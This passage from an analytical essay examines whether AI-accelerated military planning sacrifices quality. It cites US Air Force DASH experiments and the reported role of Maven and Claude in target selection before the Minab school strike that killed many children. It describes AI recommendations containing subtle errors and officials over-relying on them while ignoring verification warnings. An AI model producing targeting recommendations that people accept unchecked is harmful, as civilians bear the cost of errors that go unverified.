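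The outcome fits Osinga's view that the speed reading holds for tactics but not for strategy. But it is one war, and nobody can say whether a slower campaign would have achieved more. The number of targets is also a poor measure of tempo in Boyd's sense, since it doesn't show how many strikes destroyed something Iran's leaders depended on. Some of the pace may have come from having more aircraft and missiles rather than from Maven.

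### Does faster mean worse?

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), that tested whether quick plans are careless, as people who put orientation first often suspect. The Air Force said that in the first experiment, AI made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes.

| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose weapons for targets already identified | Plan responses to problems across air, sea, space and other domains |
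| People alone | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| With AI | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Quality | Officially on par with people | 97 percent usable for the best tool, 48 percent for people |

For DASH 2, seven teams had two weeks to build their software. The Air Force then compared crews working alone with crews using the tools, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Major General Robert Claude was less positive about quality than the official account, saying in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that not all of the AI plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Both accounts can be true, because tools that make mistakes can still match people if the people make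 mistakes too.

Subtle errors matter more when there are thousands of plans. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one minute checking each of 6,000 solutions would need 100 hours. The Department of War mentions one algorithm whose recommendations were 70 percent valid, and at that rate 1,800 of the 6,000 would be faulty. Brehmer's point about delays also applies here. The software saves time on writing plans, but officers may spend that time checking them, or fail to check them properly.

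The DASH 3 result is the strongest evidence that speed need not reduce quality. The figures come from Deb Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account. But 97 percent is only the best tool's score. The officers were working under deliberate stress on problems outside their normal training, so 48 percent is probably a poor guide to their usual performance. Organisers had to add weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include it. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

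The evidence therefore favours the speed reading for planning within a given picture, since the best software was both quicker and more accurate. The published results don't show how the tools would perform against an enemy who feeds them false data. The Air Force seems to want harder tests. Deb Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that a later sprint turned to game theory and ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, but she gives no times or quality scores for it.

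### The Minab school strike

On the first day of Epic Fury, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 182. A US official told The Washington Post (2026) that the early findings of a Pentagon inquiry pointed to US fault.

The reported causes have more to do with a false picture of the site than with processing speed. The military believed it was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, partly because its intelligence was out of date, according to sources cited by KEYT. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, as Semafor notes, but a reviewer would have had to compare them with older images to see the change. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a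 Los Angeles Times report, investigators identified two central failures: the military missed the analyst's note, and its systems did not share data.

So one person had corrected the picture, but the correction never reached the people who chose the target. Haste may have made this worse. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were in the targeting platform.

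AI's part in the strike is much less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that human error was more probable. They also said that Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Decoder, by contrast, says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Bloomberg reported in September that Pentagon investigators had found overreliance on AI to be one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Micah Erfan, 2026) summarises that investigation, but its headline goes further than the findings.

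Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, it's still unclear how much the software influenced that decision. Johnson cites studies in which people deferred to machines more often when stressed and short of time. It would help to know whether the person who approved the strike saw the alert and how long they spent on the target.

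The Pentagon's inquiry may contain the answers. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that investigators sent their findings in April to US Central Command, which ran the campaign, and that members of Congress demanded the findings' release in July. By October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026).

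Maven's accuracy figures don't settle the question either. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven was about 60 percent accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures are for an older version of the system. They also measure how well it recognises objects in images, whereas the mistake at Minab was about what a building was used for.

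Minab supports the orientation reading, because striking faster could not have corrected a record that was years out of date. It doesn't show that AI raised the rate of such mistakes, since a slow staff with the same record might have chosen the same target. But a faster pace leads to more mistakes even when the error rate stays the same. If one target in 1,000 is based on an outdated record, a force that strikes 100 targets will probably hit none of those, while one that strikes 13,000 should expect to hit 13.

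Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). A program that compares old and new images of every target could detect new walls around a school without slowing the campaign much. But the platform already had alerts before the strike on Minab, so the new checks will help only if an unresolved warning can hold up a strike.
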